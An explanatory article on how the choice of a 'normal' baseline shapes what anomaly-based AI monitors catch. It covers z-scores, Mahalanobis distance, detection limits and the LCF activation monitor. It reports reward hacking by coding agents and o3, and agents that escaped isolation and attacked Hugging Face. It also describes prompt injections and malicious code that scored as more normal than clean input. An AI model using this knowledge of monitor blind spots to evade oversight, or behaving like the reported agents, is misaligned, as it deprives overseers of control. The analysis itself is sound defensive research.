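# How the choice of a "normal" baseline shapes what anomaly-based AI monitors can catch

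## What does an anomaly-based AI monitor compare behaviour with?

Anomaly-based monitoring supervises an AI system by comparing what it does with behaviour that its operators regard as normal, and flagging whatever differs by more than a set amount. The system may be a chatbot or an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The method is older than modern AI. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and security teams to spot stolen passwords. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". For an AI system, someone has to supply that concept. The behaviour that the monitor treats as normal is its baseline, or reference distribution. In practice, operators represent it with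 a sample of data, another model or a comparison group.

There is no settled way to choose a baseline. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring AI after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the gaps that emerged, including how to set baselines and how to decide which deviations should trigger a review.

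### The parts of a monitor

The first part of the comparison is a record of the model's behaviour. An output monitor scores what a model writes or does. For an agent, that mostly means its tool calls, which are the instructions it sends to other software. *TraceAegis* (2025), one such monitor, needs only the inputs and outputs of each tool and the order of the calls. A company can collect these at its network gateway even if the agent's vendor keeps the prompts and reasoning confidential.

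An activation monitor instead examines a model's activations, the internal numerical states a neural network computes while processing an input. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment. Reading these lists requires direct access to the running model, which developers and hosting companies have but ordinary customers usually don't.

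Raw records of behaviour are usually hard to compare. Two coding agents may both be looking for the definition of a function, but if they work on different projects, their commands will share few words. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore uses a language model to summarise each tool call without the project-specific details. It then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The numbers a monitor compares are called its features. The conversion already limits what the monitor can catch, because it can't distinguish between two actions with the same summary.

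For the remaining parts it helps to follow one monitor through. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built an activation monitor, LCF for short, that works as follows:

1. The reference data is a trusted set, that is, a set of examples on which the operators believe the system behaved well. Here it consists of 200 ordinary requests.
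2. For each request, LCF records how the activations change from one layer to the next at the end of the input. The average change and the usual spread around it, taken over the 200 requests, form the baseline.
3. When a new request arrives, LCF measures how far its changes lie from the average, relative to the usual spread, and combines the layers into a single number. This is the anomaly score, a number saying how far an observation lies from the baseline.
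4. If the score exceeds a threshold, LCF raises a flag. All of this happens before the model has written a word of its answer.

Min and colleagues use the same 200 requests to set the threshold. They score each request against statistics from the other 199, then choose the threshold that a tenth of the scores exceed. Estimating the baseline's statistics and the threshold from reference data is called calibration. The reference data therefore determines both the baseline and how far a request can deviate from it before the monitor flags it. The expected false-alarm rate of a tenth is an estimate for requests that resemble those 200. In tests on models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off), LCF wrongly flagged between 12 and 16 percent of clean requests.

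Monitors differ in what they do after flagging an anomaly. LCF withholds the model's answer and returns a safe stock message. Hodoscope only directs a human reviewer to the actions that look most distinctive, and the reviewer decides whether anything is wrong. The choice of response affects how many false alarms an operator can tolerate, because dismissing one takes a reviewer a minute, whereas automatic blocking deprives a user of an answer. Many organisations seem not to have chosen a response. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

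### Monitors that start from a description of misbehaviour

The main alternative is to specify what the monitor should look for. The simplest version is a written rule. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task), includes a check for agents that edit the files used to test their code. A second version is a classifier, a program that learns to recognise misbehaviour from labelled examples. One such classifier is LLMScan, which Min and colleagues compare with their own monitor. It needs new labelled examples for each model and each kind of attack. A third version is a language model judge, which reads a transcript and reports anything that looks like cheating. In *EvilGenie*, this kind of judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

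A monitor that looks for known failures lets unfamiliar behaviour pass by default, while an anomaly-based monitor flags it. This is the main reason people want anomaly-based monitors, which don't need a list of known failures. Such lists are hard to write. Ruff and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies often don't exist and that, where they do, they seldom cover all the forms an anomaly can take.

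A capable judge doesn't remove the problem. In SWE-bench, a benchmark where agents repair known software faults, some agents ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, and copied the official repair from the history. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the exploit only after they gave it a report explaining what had gone wrong.

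Anomaly-based monitors are not necessarily better overall. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a small direct comparison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, searched one set of runs for cheating in two ways, by picking out unusually high scores and by asking a language model to look for cheating. Both methods found the same two cases. The language model found two more, and the score filter found one more. Five cases are too few to rank the methods, but they show that each missed cheating the other caught. Both also produced so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs to read by hand.

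### Five sources of "normal"

The most direct source of a baseline is a trusted set, meaning examples of behaviour that people have checked. A bank with a customer-service chatbot might ask staff to read five hundred conversations, keep the ones in which the chatbot behaved properly, and compare new conversations with those. Checking takes labour, so trusted sets tend to be small and to contain cases that people find easy to check. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) deliberately limited their trusted set to easy questions, and their monitors then had to detect misbehaviour on hard ones.

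Using the system's own past behaviour as the baseline takes less work, because nobody has to check it. If an email assistant has sent about ten messages a day for months and then sends four hundred one morning, the jump stands out even though nobody decided that ten was the right number.

An operator with many similar systems can compare each one with its peers. If a retailer runs fifty copies of a refund agent on similar cases, and one copy approves three times as many refunds as the others, someone should look at it. Hodoscope similarly compares several models on the same tasks, or one model across different sets of tasks. Peer comparison requires no history, so an operator can use it from the first day of a deployment.

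A fourth option is a reference model, a second model whose activations or outputs serve as the baseline for the monitored one. For example, a company that downloads a customised version of a freely available model, without knowing who customised it, can run the original alongside it and see where their answers differ. CleanGen, a backdoor defence that Min and colleagues tested, compares the two models' outputs one word fragment at a time. A reference model provides a baseline for the exact request at hand, which a stored sample cannot do, but the company has to pay to run two models and has to trust the original.

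Finally, "normal" may come from a written specification. Ruff and colleagues give laws as an example of a concept of normality that people set rather than estimate from data. A travel-booking agent might have instructions to use three named websites, spend no more than $800 and ask before paying. A $900 booking then counts as abnormal even if the agent has made one every week for a year. This resembles the rule-based monitors above, except that a specification lists what the agent may do, and anything else is suspect.

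### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

An anomaly score measures difference from a baseline, and difference is only loosely related to harm. The table gives a case for each combination.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | One coding model copies answers from a project's history far more often than other models do | An email assistant receives a message containing a harmless piece of computer code |
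| Not unusual | A model cheats in every run of a task | A coding agent runs the tests after editing a file |

The top left cell is the case where an anomaly-based monitor is useful. The example comes from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed. Hodoscope's comparison of models highlighted a cluster of history-reading commands from MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers closed the loophole, that model's score fell from 50 percent to 18.8 percent.

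The bottom left cell contains the first of two gaps, which is harmful behaviour that is not unusual. METR found that o3, an OpenAI model, cheated in 0.7 percent of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. A monitor whose baseline consisted of o3's own runs on that task would have had no honest runs for comparison.

Cheating can undermine a baseline even when it occurs in only a minority of runs. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, reports that 16 percent of successful runs on METR's hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. If an operator used those successful runs as the baseline and flagged the most unusual tenth, more than a third of the cheating runs would go unflagged, even if every flagged run involved cheating.

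Peers can also misbehave together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An attacker would have looked typical when compared with the other agents exchanging messages, but unusual when compared with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the same experiments.

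The top right cell contains the other gap, unusual behaviour that is harmless. Code is unusual in most email, so it is likely to score high even if it does no damage. Zhong and colleagues also warn that many of the patterns Hodoscope finds are legitimate differences in strategy. An operator can reduce these false alarms by adding the harmless cases to the baseline or raising the threshold, but either change may also let through harmful behaviour that resembles those cases.

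### Measuring the errors

Suppose an operator knows that 20 of 1,000 agent runs contained misbehaviour and the other 980 were acceptable. The monitor flags 15 of the 20, so its detection rate, the share of misbehaviour that it flags, is 75 percent (many papers call this the true-positive rate). It also flags 49 of the 980, so its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags, is 5 percent. Even with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 49 of the 64 flags are false alarms, because acceptable runs are so much more common.

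Lowering the threshold can raise both of these rates but never reduce them, so neither means much without the other. Researchers therefore often report AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a random case of misbehaviour scores higher than a random acceptable case. The 1,000 runs give 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one bad run and one acceptable run. If the bad run scores higher in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every bad run scores higher than every acceptable one.

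Johnston and colleagues trained two language models to answer some questions properly and others by a faulty rule of thumb, then tested whether monitors could distinguish the two from the models' internal workings. Some monitors did so well on particular tasks, but none did across all models and tasks. In the comparison by Min and colleagues, LLMScan, which used labelled examples of attacks, reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more in three of four cases when detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Labelled examples are useful for detecting known attacks, but they are scarce outside the laboratory. Rao and colleagues describe the lack of reliable labels as a barrier to monitoring deployed systems. Without them, an operator often can't calculate such figures for live traffic.

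The figures also depend on how well the baseline represents acceptable behaviour. Selection is the choice of which cases enter the reference data, and a good answer can look strange if that data includes nothing like it. Contamination is the presence of misbehaviour in the baseline data. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) argue in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* that the usual assumption of clean data rarely holds. Drift is change over time in the behaviour or in the conditions that produce it, so a baseline that fitted a system in January may not fit it in June.

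## Why can the same act be normal against one baseline and anomalous against another?

An anomaly score depends on the baseline as much as on the behaviour, so a monitor can give the same act very different scores. This is already true of the simplest score. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between an observation and the baseline's average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the observation, μ is the mean of the reference data, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the data spread around the mean.

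Suppose an assistant writes a reply that is 30 percent code. The table shows how this reply scores against the assistant's emails, its coding help, and an equal mix of both.

| Baseline | Mean share of code | Standard deviation | z-score of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 2% | 2 points | +14 |
| Coding help | 50% | 20 points | −1 |
| Equal mix | 26% | about 28 points | +0.14 |

The mix has a larger standard deviation than either group because it also includes the gap between their means. The variance (the standard deviation squared) averages (4 + 400) / 2 = 202 within the two groups. Each group's mean lies 24 points from the overall mean, which adds 24² = 576. The total variance is 778, so the standard deviation is about 28.

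It's tempting to read a z-score of 14 as a probability. On a bell curve, fewer than one case in 10⁴⁰ would lie that far out. But the share of code can't fall below zero and many emails contain none, so the curve has a different shape. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every shape, guarantees only that at most 1/14² of cases, or about 0.5 percent, lie 14 or more standard deviations from the mean. (Conformal p-values avoid the problem by ranking a new score among the scores of reference cases.)

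### Broad and narrow baselines

The mixed baseline does worst here because its mean falls between emails and coding replies. A typical email is 0.86 standard deviations below that mean and a typical coding reply is 0.86 above, so the monitor ranks an email that is 30 percent code as more normal than an email with the usual 2 percent code. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a geometric version of the problem, in which a point is close to the average of a collection but differs from every member of it.

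With a threshold of three standard deviations, a monitor using the email baseline flags any reply with more than 8 percent code. A monitor using the coding baseline would flag only replies with more than 110 percent code or less than −10 percent, which is impossible. The mixed baseline also sets limits that no reply can exceed. An operator could use the coding or mixed baseline for years without a single flag on this feature, and might take the lack of flags as a sign that nothing is wrong.

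An email that is 30 percent code would still look normal if the monitor compared it with its nearest neighbours in the reference data instead of with the mean, because many coding replies contain that much code. A broad baseline lets an agent do in one task whatever is ordinary in another. To prevent this, the monitor needs information about the request, so that it can use the email baseline when the user has asked for an email.

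Narrow baselines have their own drawbacks, most obviously false alarms over harmless content such as code in an email. A message that is only 10 percent code is already four standard deviations above the mean for emails, and an activation monitor calibrated on ordinary emails could flag it too.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured this effect in programs that AI agents had written to play games and run simulated services. For each program, a monitor learned the usual ranges of recorded statistics from 20 normal runs. The researchers then changed the environment. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the monitor missed only 5 percent of the cases in which a program failed after a change, and it raised false alarms on at most 3 percent of runs in the unchanged game. But it also raised an alarm in 69 percent of the cases where the program coped with the change,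 so its false-alarm rate was low only under the conditions in which it had been calibrated.

Narrow baselines also leave little data for each comparison. If an operator splits 10,000 reviewed conversations by fifty tasks and five languages, each baseline gets 40 on average. With 40 examples, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 11 percent, even when the data follow a bell curve. The threshold is even harder to estimate. If the operator wants to flag 1 percent of acceptable replies, fewer than one of the 40 examples should lie above the threshold, so there is little evidence for where to set it.

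### Combining several features

Most monitors use many features, and checking each one separately can miss an odd combination. Suppose a coding agent averages 10 file edits and 10 test runs per session. Both counts have a standard deviation of 4, and their correlation is 0.9 because the agent usually tests what it edits. One session has 16 edits and 16 test runs, and another has 16 edits and 4 test runs. All four counts are 1.5 standard deviations from their means, but the second session is clearly the odd one because it combines many edits with few tests.

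The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to cover such cases:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x and μ are lists of numbers, one for each feature. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The formula is easier to read in an equivalent form, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) use in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*:

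d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

This version first rotates the axes so that the reference data are uncorrelated along them. Each y is the observation's distance from the mean along one of the new axes, and each λ is the variance of the reference data along that axis.

In the example, the variance is 30.4 along the axis "more edits and more tests" but only 1.6 along the axis "more edits and fewer tests". Both sessions are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance (y² = 72), but the session with 16 tests scores √(72/30.4), or about 1.5, while the session with 4 tests scores √(72/1.6), or about 6.7. The formula divides by the variance, so deviations count most in directions where the baseline varies little. The reference data almost never contain even modest deviations in those directions.

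These low-variance directions can matter even when they look like noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether the activations of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could be used to detect pictures of house numbers. The nine directions with the most variance carried almost everything the classifier needed for its own task. It was 94.1 percent accurate using only those nine and 20.5 percent accurate using only the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detecting the unfamiliar pictures, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the nine. They even did slightly better than all 512 together.

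The way distance from normal is measured also matters for text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance from the safe average separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

Broadening the baseline weakens this advantage. Suppose the operator adds documentation work, in which edits need no tests, to the baseline. Suppose also that this removes the correlation between edits and tests but leaves their means and standard deviations the same. The variance along "more edits and fewer tests" then rises from 1.6 to 16, and the session with 4 tests scores 2.1 instead of 6.7.

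Small variances are also the hardest to estimate. With 200 reference requests, as many as Min and colleagues used for LCF, and 4,096 activations for each, the data can vary in at most 199 directions. The other 3,897 have an estimated variance of zero, and the formula fails. Engineers can ignore those directions, but then the monitor can't detect deviations in them. They can instead add a small constant to every variance, but the constant's size then affects how strange a deviation looks, and the reference data give no basis for choosing it.

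### A limit on every detector

No choice of score or threshold can separate behaviours that look alike in the recorded features. Let P be the distribution of acceptable behaviour and Q the distribution of misbehaviour, both described in those features. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every detector,

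detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof takes two lines:

1. Let A be the set of observations that the detector flags, so its detection rate is Q(A) and its false-positive rate is P(A).
2. The difference Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets, which is TV(P, Q) by definition.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to software meant to detect AI-written essays. If one student's writing lies at a distance of 0.05 from the AI's, and the university allows a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent for any student, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI-written essays, however good its design.

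Garland also calculates a minimum false-positive rate for a varied population. If a tenth of the students write within 0.05 of AI output, a detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 percent of honest work on average. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The same arithmetic would apply to a company's agents if a tenth of their legitimate work, such as security testing, looked much like an attack. One remedy Garland proposes is to profile each student's writing from several submissions, which amounts to using a narrower baseline.

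More observations can help too. Garland cites earlier work showing that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance is δ. For a distance of 0.05, that is roughly 400 samples, up to a constant factor. An agent may well take 400 actions in a day, but they are rarely independent.

The total variation distance sets only an upper limit on the detection rate, and a monitor with a low false-positive rate may fall far below it. Suppose an agent sends files outside the company in 10 percent of acceptable sessions and 40 percent of bad ones, and the monitor records only whether files were sent. The total variation distance is 0.30, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the limit on the detection rate is 30.1 percent. But the best this monitor can do at that rate is flag a random one in a hundred of the sessions with outgoing files, which catches 0.4 percent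 of the bad sessions. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) reports a similar gap for a privacy attack that tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the best test detects about 0.2 percent of cases, while the total variation limit is 10.1 percent.

Suppose the monitor also records where the files went, and they went to an unapproved address in 0.1 percent of acceptable sessions and 35 percent of bad ones. By flagging only the sessions with an unapproved address, the monitor catches 35 percent of the misbehaviour at the same false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The limit holds for a given set of features, and recording another feature can increase the distance between the distributions but never reduce it.

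Cao and colleagues found a real case of this in programs containing checks that the agents had written. The researchers learned from 20 normal runs how often each check usually failed. Flagging unusual numbers of failed checks missed 61 percent of the breakdowns in Seaquest. When the researchers also counted how often each check passed, they missed only 15 percent, with almost the same false-alarm rate. One program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check neither passed nor failed. The number of failed checks looked normal, and only the missing passes showed the problem. The researchers had chosen the settings using the same data that produced these results. On other programs, the method missed 11 to 20 percent of failures in those written by OpenAI's Codex and 48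 percent in those written by six other models.

### Unfamiliar data with a high likelihood

If an operator knew both distributions, the best detector would flag the observations with the highest ratio Q(x)/P(x), a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. An anomaly-based monitor has no sample of Q, so the obvious substitute is to estimate P alone and flag whatever is improbable under it. Researchers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs drawn from a different distribution than the reference data, have tested this method thoroughly and found that it can fail badly.

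*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known failure, which involves a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Such a model assigns a likelihood to any image, which should be low for images unlike the training data. But the model assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

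Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap partly to the variance of the data. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so points clustered there get a higher average likelihood than the more widely spread points used to fit the curve. The mixed baseline of emails and code failed in much the same way, because anything near its middle counted as normal.

The follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. A biased coin shows why. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads, so a run of 1,000 heads should raise suspicion. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

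Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect estimate of P would not reliably identify anomalies, because a probability density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the pauses between an agent's tool calls average 10 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which short pauses are the most common. If the operator records each pause in seconds, the density at 0.1 seconds is about 20 times the density at 30 seconds, so the longer pause looks more anomalous. If the operator records the logarithm of each pause instead, the density at 30 seconds is about 15 times the density at 0.1 seconds, so the shorter pause looks more anomalous, even though both records contain the same information.

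Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any ranking of the data, there is a reversible change of description under which the densities follow that ranking. With two or more features, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They concede that engineers rarely choose features to mislead a detector. Their proofs cover only continuous data, but they note that text also involves arbitrary choices that change the probabilities, such as how to split words into fragments.

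Mahalanobis distance stays the same when the features are rescaled or linearly combined, so switching from seconds to minutes has no effect, but taking logarithms can change it.

### Likelihood ratios and the second baseline

One repair is to divide by the likelihood under a second model, the background model, which represents data in general. The score is then a ratio:

S(x) = P_background(x) / P_normal(x)

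A high score means that x has a higher density among data in general than among normal data. A reversible change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to plain densities does not apply. Dividing can also remove the effect of surface features unrelated to whether the input is normal. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) adapted this idea from images and DNA sequences to text, using small language models.

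Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tried it with much larger models. They fine-tuned a copy of a pretrained language model on the normal data and used the original as the background model. In one test, the normal data were posts from online newsgroups and the unfamiliar data were sentences from film reviews. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means it almost always rated the film-review sentences as more normal than the newsgroup posts. The film-review sentences were much shorter, and a language model multiplies one probability for each word fragment. If every fragment has a probability of 0.1, a text of 10 fragments gets 10⁻¹⁰ and a text of 200 gets 10⁻²⁰⁰, whatever they are about. Dividing by the original model's likelihood largely cancels the effect of length,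 and the AUROC rose to 1.000.

However, the ratio does not always help. The table compares the two scores on Zhang and colleagues' data and on image results from *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022).

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
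| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Pictures of clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 |
| Pictures of clothes | House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result on text messages to their choice of background model. They used a pretrained language model, which represents ordinary human language, but spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelled message is improbable under both models, so the ratio need not be high. The background model is a second baseline, and choosing it involves guessing what anomalies look like. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on spam, the AUROC for text messages reached 1.000, but this required examples of what they wanted to detect.

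### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of anomaly, however much normal data it has. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of normal examples grows, for every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

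One obstacle to detection is that acceptable behaviour and misbehaviour can overlap. Suppose that replies with 30 percent code occur in both. To make the fewest errors, a monitor should flag these replies if most come from misbehaviour and pass them if most don't. The operator can't tell which is the case from the reference data, which contain only acceptable behaviour, even after collecting a million more examples. Fang and colleagues prove that, if all possible distributions are allowed, detection is therefore not learnable for any detector that does more than give every input the same answer.

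They also show that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and unfamiliar data don't overlap. This happens if the rules the algorithm can choose from have limited complexity, as those of a fixed-size neural network normally do, and can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as normal. In ordinary classification, limited complexity usually makes learning possible.

Their positive results need assumptions about the anomalies. If there are only finitely many possible normal distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each normal distribution, the family of detection rules must contain a single rule that is close to the best available both on the normal data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".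 An operator who wants a guarantee has to assume limits on the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor might face, which makes a method meant for unknown failures somewhat less appealing.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where roughly the same number of examples must suffice for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. But a guarantee of eventual success doesn't tell someone running a monitor whether their 200 examples are enough.

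*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that, for a certain class of problems, backdoor detectors with vanishing error exist exactly when a corresponding out-of-distribution detection problem is learnable.

### Recent detectors for language models

Much of the work above concerns images or older language models, but in 2026 researchers adapted OOD detection to newer language models. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual word fragments and improves detection in summarisation and translation. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each prediction of the next fragment as a classification, and so can use OOD methods to find errors in a model's reasoning.

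Ganguly and colleagues ran the broadest test. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It converts each prompt into embeddings with three different models, measures where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours in the safe data, and flags prompts whose measurements are improbable. On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the better of two versions had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994. Older OOD methods did much worse on the same data. Several scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank toxic text as more normal than safe text, the same failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found in images.

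The high scores call for caution because the safe examples in these tests came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, while the toxic ones came from other sources, such as social media posts. A detector could score well by flagging any post that doesn't look like an instruction, including harmless ones. Ganguly and colleagues partly address this with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. One version of T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 there, but it flagged about a quarter of the safe prompts when its threshold was set to catch 95 percent of harmful ones. Its AUROC was only 0.61 on BeaverTails and 0.58 on XSTest, two collections of adversarial prompts.

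Ganguly and colleagues also tried a baseline that they expected to fail. They took pairs of chatbot responses that human raters had compared, and treated the preferred response in each pair as safe and the rejected one as harmful. The "safe" responses included lists of profanities, and some pairs differed by a single word. Every method they tried, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. But with a baseline of carefully chosen safe text, T3 reached 0.98 against a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as students' questions.

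## How does the choice of trusted examples affect monitors that read a model's activations?

When a monitor measures the share of code in a message, its operator can see why emails and coding help produce different baselines. Activations are harder to inspect. Each layer of Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, produces 4,096 numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone could name. The operator can choose the example requests but has to accept whatever definition of "normal" their activations produce.

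Min and colleagues calibrate Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), an activation monitor, on about 200 ordinary requests. They ran it on the same models with several different baselines, which makes it a good case to study in detail.

### From 200 requests to one score

LCF's premise is that an ordinary request changes the activations smoothly from layer to layer, whereas a backdoor trigger or a jailbreak makes them jump. If hℓ is the list of activations from layer ℓ, the calculation runs as follows:

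1. Subtract each layer's activations from the next layer's: δℓ = hℓ₊₁ − hℓ.
2. Turn every number in δℓ into a z-score, using its mean and standard deviation over the reference requests. Square these z-scores, add them up and take the square root. This gives one distance per layer, sℓ.
3. Turn each sℓ into a z-score as well, zℓ, because distances are larger in some layers than in others.
4. Combine the layers' z-scores into the anomaly score, D, with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the layers vary together.
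5. Raise a flag if D exceeds the threshold.

As in any Mahalanobis distance, the activations that hardly vary in the reference data count most in the second step. For a typical request, the 4,096 squared z-scores average about 1, so the distance is about √4,096 = 64. If 41 of the activations (1 percent) lie ten standard deviations from their means, the distance rises to about 90. An activation that hardly varies across the reference requests can therefore dominate the score when it changes, and the choice of reference requests determines which activations those are.

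This step also ignores correlations within a layer, so LCF doesn't have to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers from 200 examples. As a result, LCF can miss an unusual combination of activations within a layer if each is unremarkable on its own. It accounts for correlations only between layers, of which the tested models have 28 to 48. Even that is a lot to estimate from 200 examples, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one in which the layers are uncorrelated. The data determine the proportions of the blend.

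### The same code among emails and among coding questions

Min and colleagues tested LCF on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which are small by current standards, at 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the backdoor tests they trained 56 versions, one for each combination of the four models, seven kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours (insulting the user and refusing to help). With 200 ordinary instructions as the baseline, LCF missed an average of 0.7 to 4.2 percent of triggered requests, leaving out two versions that also misbehaved on ordinary requests. With the same kind of baseline, LCF flagged 92 to 100 percent of one style of jailbreak, in which the user tells the model to play an AI without rules.

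The tests on prompt injections are more informative about the baseline. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model has to process, such as an email. The tests used 100 emails and 100 coding questions from BIPIA, a benchmark for such attacks, along with two altered copies of each. One copy contained an irrelevant instruction in words, such as to answer in cipher, and the other contained malicious code. LCF's baseline was clean emails for the emails and clean coding questions for the coding questions.

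It flagged every injection written in words, in both settings and on all four models. The results for injected code depended on the setting:

| Model | Detection rate, emails | Detection rate, coding questions | False-positive rate, coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 43% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 88% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 19% |

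This probably happens for the same reason that a reply with 30 percent code looked extreme among emails but ordinary among coding help. Activations that respond to code vary little across clean emails, so any code stands out. They vary a lot across coding questions, where malicious code may shift them no more than ordinary code does.

In one of the printed examples, a user asks about an error in a Python program, and the injection tells the assistant to insert a command that would give someone at another address control of the computer. On Llama-3, the clean question scored 4.24 and the question with the attack scored 3.65, both below the threshold of 5.57, so adding the attack made the request look slightly more normal. The same question with a harmless instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher scored 16.47. For 17 of the 100 coding questions, the version with malicious code scored no higher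 than the clean one.

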